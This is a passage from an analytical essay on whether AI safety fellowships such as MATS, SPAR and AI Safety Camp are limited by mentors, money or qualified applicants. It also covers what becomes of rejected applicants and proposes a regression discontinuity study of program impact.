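Kidd made a similar point about training a few years earlier, when MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants. He wrote that new researchers often need an apprenticeship with one of a "scarce group of mentors", while MATS was rejecting many very proficient researchers and engineers. This suggests that good mentors were harder to find than good fellows, although he didn't compare the two directly.

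Many more people are probably willing to mentor than MATS considers good enough, which would explain how mentors can be scarce even though many apply. By one of Kidd's estimates, mentor applications to MATS more than double every year, and MATS declines most of them.

Even the mentors MATS selects probably have room for more fellows than it can fund. People who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 asked for an average of 2.6 scholars each. If the 38 whom MATS accepted wanted as many, they could have taken:

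38 × 2.6 ≈ 99 scholars

MATS expected to have 80 places. The selected mentors may have asked for fewer scholars than those not selected, since some later took fewer than MATS offered them. But there is little sign that a lack of acceptable mentors limited the size of that cohort.

The scarcity of good mentors also depends on who judges them. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd explains that MATS promised anonymity to the advisers who rate its mentor applicants so that they could be honest. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the advisers are rejecting weak researchers or good ones whose topics they find unpromising. MATS may also set a high standard because it has more applicants than it needs. If its budget doubled, it might accept people it now turns down.

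Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee. A fellowship mentor gives a few hours a week for about three months and can then stop, while an employer has to supervise a junior researcher all year and pay a salary. A senior researcher might be happy to take two MATS fellows every summer but have no room for a junior hire, so there can be a surplus of offers to mentor and a shortage of supervisors at the same time.

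At SPAR, where each mentor decides how many people to take, intake partly follows the number of projects. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, projects rose by about 63% and mentees by about 29%, so the average fell from 3.9 mentees per project to about 3.1. If mentors had been the only limit, and new mentors had wanted as many mentees as existing ones, the average would have stayed the same. New mentors may have preferred smaller teams or found fewer applicants who suited their projects.

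### Unfilled places

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that fellowships, courses and projects get far more applicants than they can accept. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Both can be true if most applicants don't meet the programs' standards.

Żurek's data on empty places still seems to be unpublished, and programs that publish figures mostly filled their places. MATS came within three of its target in winter 2024–25 and had a waiting list in summer 2026, and SPAR took far more people than it expected in autumn 2025. The empty places must therefore be mostly at other programs. This is plausible, because the best-known programs get the most applicants and a program that can't fill its places has little reason to announce it.

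Governance fellowships are the most likely to lack qualified applicants. A job in American policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A fellowship that selects people who could take such jobs has to reject many otherwise excellent applicants. But Żurek reports only that "at least a few" governance fellowships have empty places, so most may be full.

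Many openings in operations and field-building similarly attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none who meet the employer's expectations, according to Żurek. By April 2026, Kairos had concluded that the field had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. This shortage can limit research training too, because an organization that can't find a head of operations may be unable to expand its programs even if it has money, mentors and good applicants.

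Technical fellowships can also set requirements that few newcomers meet. According to the introduction to Kidd's interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS applicants in practice need some tangible research output. Newcomers may need a place at SPAR or AI Safety Camp to produce it, so more places at those programs one year could mean more qualified applicants for MATS the next.

Places can also go unfilled because screening was rushed, or because mentors preferred having no fellow to having one who needed a lot of help. AI models could speed up screening, but Żurek writes that organizers are usually skeptical of letting them review applications, except to reject the most obvious mismatches. MATS uses a language model to grade applicants, which saves time but introduces its own errors.

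A program with empty places could test its screening by mixing 50 randomly chosen early rejections with applications that had advanced, then sending them all to mentors. If mentors wanted to interview many of the rejected applicants, the screening would be the problem. If they wanted to interview almost none, the program would be short of qualified applicants.

### Habryka and Kidd on the quality of MATS applicants

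The number of qualified applicants depends on what a program selects for. Oliver Habryka and Kidd argued about this in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*.

Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of a recent program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He conceded that they might be better machine-learning researchers than earlier participants, but thought they were worse contributors to the field.

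Kidd replied that MATS accepted a much smaller share of applicants than in 2022. He added that mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores had consistently improved. He thought Habryka's claim about half the participants was wrong and attributed the difference to a shift from theoretical to empirical research.

Habryka did not see a falling acceptance rate as evidence against his view, and would have been more surprised by a rising one. He reasoned that industry machine-learning jobs are among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world, so a program that leads to them will attract many people who want the job and have learned how to look suitable. Their applications would lower the acceptance rate even if the number of applicants who cared about AI risk stayed the same.

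He is right that the acceptance rate can't settle the question, because it would fall under either explanation. Coding scores and placements can't settle it either, since someone seeking a well-paid machine-learning job would also try to do well on both. Habryka found the mentor ratings more interesting but wanted to see them separately for each mentor. If MATS had added mentors who mainly value technical skill, average ratings could rise even if no mentor's fellows had improved. Kidd had no plots prepared and broadly accepted this explanation. He wrote that mentors did increasingly care about the ability to carry out research, which he considered a good thing.

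Much of the disagreement is therefore about what MATS should select for. Suppose 200 applicants have the technical skills that mentors want, and 70 of those also understand the arguments about AI risk well. A program with 120 places would have to turn away 80 qualified applicants if it required only the technical skills, but would have 50 places unfilled if it required both. Since mentors make most of the decisions, their standard determines how many people get in. By that standard, MATS isn't short of qualified applicants, but a funder who shares Habryka's standard might reasonably conclude that MATS should be smaller.

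MATS could test Habryka's claim directly by having fellows explain the main arguments about AI risk, without internet access or AI help, at the start and end of each cohort. It could also track fellows' later jobs, especially whether they stayed in safety work when offered better-paid work on making AI more capable.

### Whether more places would have meant more researchers

Stephen McAleese, who counts staff at AI safety organizations, found that the number of technical staff grew 21% a year and the number of technical organizations grew 24%. This is close to Kidd's estimate of 25% annual growth in employed research talent, but Kidd gave McAleese data on organizations, so the two estimates may not be independent.

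Readers of McAleese's analysis pointed out that he counts people at organizations known for AI safety, which leaves out many academics and others who do similar work elsewhere. One reader thought growth appeared to be leveling off in 2025, but McAleese replied that the year wasn't over. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another.

The technical count is probably too low. McAleese counts about 620 active technical staff in 2025, and growth of 21% would mean that roughly 110 of those posts were new that year. MATS had 175 fellows in its two cohorts around that time. If 80% of them went on to work in AI safety, as MATS reports for earlier alumni, that would be 140 people. Some would have replaced people who left, and others already had jobs in the field, but it's hard to believe that a single program supplied more people than there were new posts.

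Even a generous correction leaves many more fellows than new jobs. McAleese counts another 489 people in non-technical work. If both groups grow by 21% from 2025 to 2026, they will add about 230 posts. Paid full-time fellowships will train around 1,000 people over the same period, so the true number of new posts would have to be more than four times as high to give each fellow one. Some fellows don't want a new job right away because they are returning to university or already have an employer.

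Another 50 fellowship places might therefore add very few researchers. If employers can supervise and pay for 100 new hires and 150 trained people want the jobs, training 50 more would give employers more choice, but they would still hire 100. The number of researchers would grow only if some openings would otherwise go unfilled, or if the extra fellows became independent researchers or started organizations.

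The employers MATS interviewed wanted people who could work independently, and a fellowship gives some participants enough practice to reach that level. It also gives employers a reference from someone they trust, which MATS found to be the strongest hiring signal. About 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations, which may create jobs for others.

But not every fellow is ready for those jobs. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 41% of the 56 scholars they evaluated (about 23) could get an offer from the safety team of an AI company, and that 77% (about 43) could write a first-author paper for a top conference. These were judgments of ability rather than actual offers. AI companies are among the main employers, though they are probably harder to get into than many nonprofits. The next people on the waiting list would probably have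 done slightly worse than these scholars.

Cheaper programs place a smaller share of their participants in AI safety jobs. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. SPAR alone had over 700 mentees in two rounds, so the share is at most about 11%. Kairos calls its count conservative, and many recent mentees are still students, so the figure should rise. Even so, adding 500 places at SPAR would clearly produce fewer than 500 additional researchers.

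The organizations MATS interviewed expect AI systems to take over more technical work within two to five years, so that they need fewer junior people for it and more people with good judgment about what to research. This forecast is uncertain, because MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. If it is right, programs could produce more researchers by training fewer people for longer. Several employers also said that three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

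Until about 2024, more fellowship places probably did lead to more researchers. Far fewer people were finishing fellowships then, and MATS says most of its alumni found work in the field. The case is weaker for 2026, when the number of people employers could supervise may have mattered more than the number programs could train.

### The likely bottleneck by program and period

| Program and period | Likely bottleneck | Main evidence | Confidence |
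|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | Mentors | It accepted all seven who applied | Medium |
| MATS, 2023 to mid-2025 | Money | Organizers said so in 2023, and mentors later asked for far more scholars than it had places | High |
| MATS, since mid-2025 | Money and the staff and space to use it | Good applicants on the waiting list, and a third cohort after the large grant | Medium |
| AI Safety Camp, since 2023 | Acceptable project proposals, with money deciding whether an edition runs | A steady share of proposals accepted | Medium |
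| BlueDot Impact, to early 2024 | Facilitators | Organizers said so | High |
| SPAR, since 2025 | Mentors, and how well applicants suit them | Fast growth on small budgets, and some projects with few applications | Medium |
| Some governance fellowships, 2026 | Qualified applicants | Unfilled places in unpublished data | Low |

Most of the smaller full-time fellowships are missing from the table. Pivotal, for example, hasn't published how many mentors it turned away, how many applicants met its standards, or what its budget was. With those three numbers for each round, readers could usually tell whether mentors, qualified applicants or money limited its intake.

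## What became of applicants who were turned away

The field loses a researcher to a shortage of places only if the rejected applicant never enters it another way. Someone whom MATS rejects may take a place at Astra, spend a year studying and apply again, or stay in a software job and lose interest. Application and intake numbers don't show which of these happened.

No program has published figures on how often each of these happens. The available evidence comes from surveys of people who got in, one outside assessment, and a count of people who applied again.

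### An audit of 17 programs

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 programs had published about their results. The programs include MATS, SPAR, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to search for the findings, then checked every figure on the programs' own pages.

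| Published by the program | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

She points out that programs already have what they need for a comparison, since they score applicants and keep their contact details. (She also writes that all of them reject a large majority of applicants, but AI Safety Camp accepted 65% in 2024.)

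The zero in the first row covers only published work. In the discussion below the audit, Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and shared none publicly. He didn't say whether they followed up rejected applicants.

ML4Good, which runs introductory training and wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, but no comparison group. ML4Good says it aims to add one for its next cohort.

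Some published claims are too vague to use. According to Thomas-Walters, BlueDot states that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such roles or give the number of graduates. In BlueDot's June 2024 course, only half of participants submitted the project required for a certificate. If "graduates" means people with certificates, the share of all participants who found them could be as low as 12.5%. Some of these people would have found such roles without the course. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so its organizers can never know which later steps it caused.

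### What participants say

MATS reports that 78% of the alumni who answered its 2024 survey were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The survey was answered by 46% of alumni, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is presumably a share of those who had published, since only 68% of respondents had. MATS doesn't give separate figures for the two answers, although "possibly" is a much weaker claim. About a quarter said MATS had sped up their publication by at least a month.

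Thomas-Walters finds it more telling that 30% of the alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but the answer also shows how much they valued the mentor and colleagues that MATS gave them, and without the program they might have had nobody to learn from.

MATS has also asked participants what they might have done instead of the program. Rocket and colleagues report that in summer 2023, 50% said they might have done research independently, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a tech company. The next winter, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% named work at a tech company outside alignment, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Participants could give several answers both times, and the options may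 have differed. The answers suggest that rejection would have led some people to leave the field and others to work in it alone, but the respondents had all been accepted, so they were guessing.

A newer survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their résumés (30), giving them professional connections (24) and getting them a mentor's reference (21). Better skills add to what the field can do, but the other three benefits may only help fellows beat other applicants to the same jobs.

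### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, gives the only outside estimate of how many people a program added to the field. The camp commissioned the assessment, which discloses that Arb's directors were camp alumni, though Holton investigated independently.

Arb looked up the careers of 101 people from the camp's fourth to sixth editions. It found 21 who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

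Arb also surveyed participants from all editions and received 24 responses, about a tenth of the total. Four people called the camp pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. Counting everyone who didn't answer as unaffected gives a minimum of 4 out of 249 participants, or 1.6%, for whom the camp was pivotal.

Arb estimates with 70% confidence that 5–10% of camp participants become researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. Holton had expected almost none, because people who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety.

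If Arb's rate held for the 245 people the camp's tenth edition turned away, the field would have lost 12 to 25 researchers. This is probably too high, since project leads chose the applicants they thought strongest, and some of the others will have found a place elsewhere. Still, it suggests that most rejections at this level don't lose the field a researcher, either because the person becomes one anyway or because the camp wouldn't have been enough to make them one.

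Arb's sample may accidentally include a small comparison group. Arb counts 32 participants in the fourth edition, but that is the number the camp accepted, and only 24 joined. If the 101 include people who were accepted but never took part, Arb could check how many of them went on to publish.

### People who applied again

Some rejected applicants apply again. About a quarter of MATS's applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and they did better than newcomers. By MATS's counts, returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 people whom mentors ranked (46%).

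MATS attributes most of this advantage to the early stages, where returning applicants had higher scores. But among empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage, mentors still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and only 14.6% of newcomers, even though the two groups' average scores were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44 out of 4). Mentors may have noticed improvement that the scores didn't reflect, or preferred people they already knew.

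The 569 returning applicants equal about 12% of the 4,812 completed applications from the four previous rounds. Even allowing for people who had applied several times, most earlier applicants didn't return that summer. Some had become fellows, others had jobs or places elsewhere, and an unknown number had left the field, so these figures can't show how many rejected applicants gave up. The form also asked only whether people had applied before, so the returning group may include some who had turned down an offer.

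MATS (2026) recommends recording which earlier round returning applicants came from and how far they got. That would show whether people improve after a rejection or only the strongest try again, but it wouldn't reveal anything about those who never reapply.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would exaggerate a program's effect, since the fellows were stronger to begin with. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares only people close to the cutoff:

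1. Choose the outcome in advance, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
2. Rank applicants by their scores in the selection process and find the cutoff.
3. Take those just above it, who got in, and those just below it, who didn't.
4. Look up what both groups were doing after 18 months, using public profiles and publications.
5. Estimate how the outcome changes with the score on each side, and measure the jump at the cutoff.

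If getting in makes no difference, applicants just above the admission cutoff should do only slightly better than those just below it. A clear jump in outcomes at the cutoff would be the effect of the program.

The method depends on small differences in score being mostly luck, which there is good reason to believe. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who eventually did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". At MATS, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

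One cohort is too small to measure an effect of realistic size. Suppose a study compares the 60 people just above MATS's cutoff with the 60 just below it, and finds 75% of the first group and 60% of the second working in AI safety. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 60) ≈ 8.4 percentage points

The effect would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −2 to 32, so MATS might have doubled the odds of an AI safety career or had no effect. The table shows how many people a study needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, if 60% of near misses enter the field anyway.

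| Fellows in AI safety | Near misses in AI safety | People needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | About 80 |
| 75% | 60% | About 150 |
| 70% | 60% | About 350 |
| 65% | 60% | About 1,500 |

Three MATS cohorts a year would supply about 180 people on each side of the cutoff. ARENA, Pivotal and ERA might add 60 more per side, assuming each runs two rounds with ten people per side near the cutoff. A pooled study could detect a 10-point effect with about a year and a half of applicants. That is a minimum, because estimating the slope in step 5 takes more data than comparing two percentages. The study would compare each program's fellows only with that program's own near misses and then average the differences, so it couldn't show which program worked best.

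A single cohort is large enough, however, to show whether most near misses go on to work in AI safety anyway. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. If 60% of them were working in AI safety after 18 months, the 95% range would be 48% to 72%. That wouldn't measure the effect of MATS itself. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. Surveying the whole waiting list this way would cost $3,150, about a tenth of what MATS spends on stipend and computing for one fellow.

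MATS could also get an answer before late 2027, because people who applied for its winter 2024–25 cohort passed the 18-month mark this year.

### Objections to the design

Kidd's main objection was to a different proposal, admitting some applicants by lottery. He said that mentors, who volunteer their time, choose the fellows, and that the best mentors won't work with people they didn't pick. He also thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, so he doesn't want to risk a weaker cohort for results that take 6 to 18 months. Thomas-Walters answered that her design uses past decisions and wouldn't change who gets in.

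Mentors' choices still make it harder to find a cutoff. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that among empirical-track applicants at the last stage, an applicant whom a mentor ranked outscored an unranked one only 68% of the time. The chance of being ranked doesn't jump at any one score. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* puts it at 19% for the lowest-scoring tenth, 2% for the fourth tenth and 38% for the highest. Three special routes also let people reach the last stage without the required score, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*

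A study could instead use the mentors' rankings to compare the last applicants on each list to get an offer with the first on the waiting list. Comparing applicants only within each mentor's list would make any differences in mentors' standards matter less.

Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that its courses exist mainly for the best few participants. They said that the top three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a study of the 15th and 16th applicants would miss those three. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar comment from someone else that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Neither argument is supported by data. But the marginal applicants are the right ones to study when judging whether a shortage of places held people back, because they would get any extra places.

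Turning applicants away also matters if it only delays their entry into the field. Kidd describes MATS's main goal as getting people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than placing only people who would never have got there otherwise. If all 63 people on the waiting list entered the field a year late, the field would lose 63 years of work, about as much as if six of them had given up ten-year careers. A study that checked only once, after 18 months, could miss this delay, but recording the date of each person's first job in the field would capture it.

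The design could also overstate the benefit to the field. Suppose 20 fellows and 20 near misses compete for 20 jobs. Without the program, each group would get ten. If the fellowship looks good on a résumé, the fellows might get 14 and the near misses six. The study would then find that the fellowship raised the hiring rate from 30% to 70%, although the field would gain 20 researchers either way. Ruling this out would require asking employers whom they would have hired otherwise, and Thomas-Walters found no program that had published anything like that.

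Programs could also bias the results by publishing the analysis only if it looked good. Commenters recommended registering the method publicly beforehand and having outcomes classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in.

Applicants gave their data for a selection decision, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters writes that programs would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment of their legitimate interest in using the data, and shouldn't report on individuals. If programs asked past applicants for consent now, those who left the field after a rejection would probably be the least likely to reply, which is also the problem with surveys. She suggests adding a consent checkbox to future application forms, which would avoid this. If the checkbox were in place for applicants who get their decisions in spring 2027, the first 18-month results would be available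 in late 2028.
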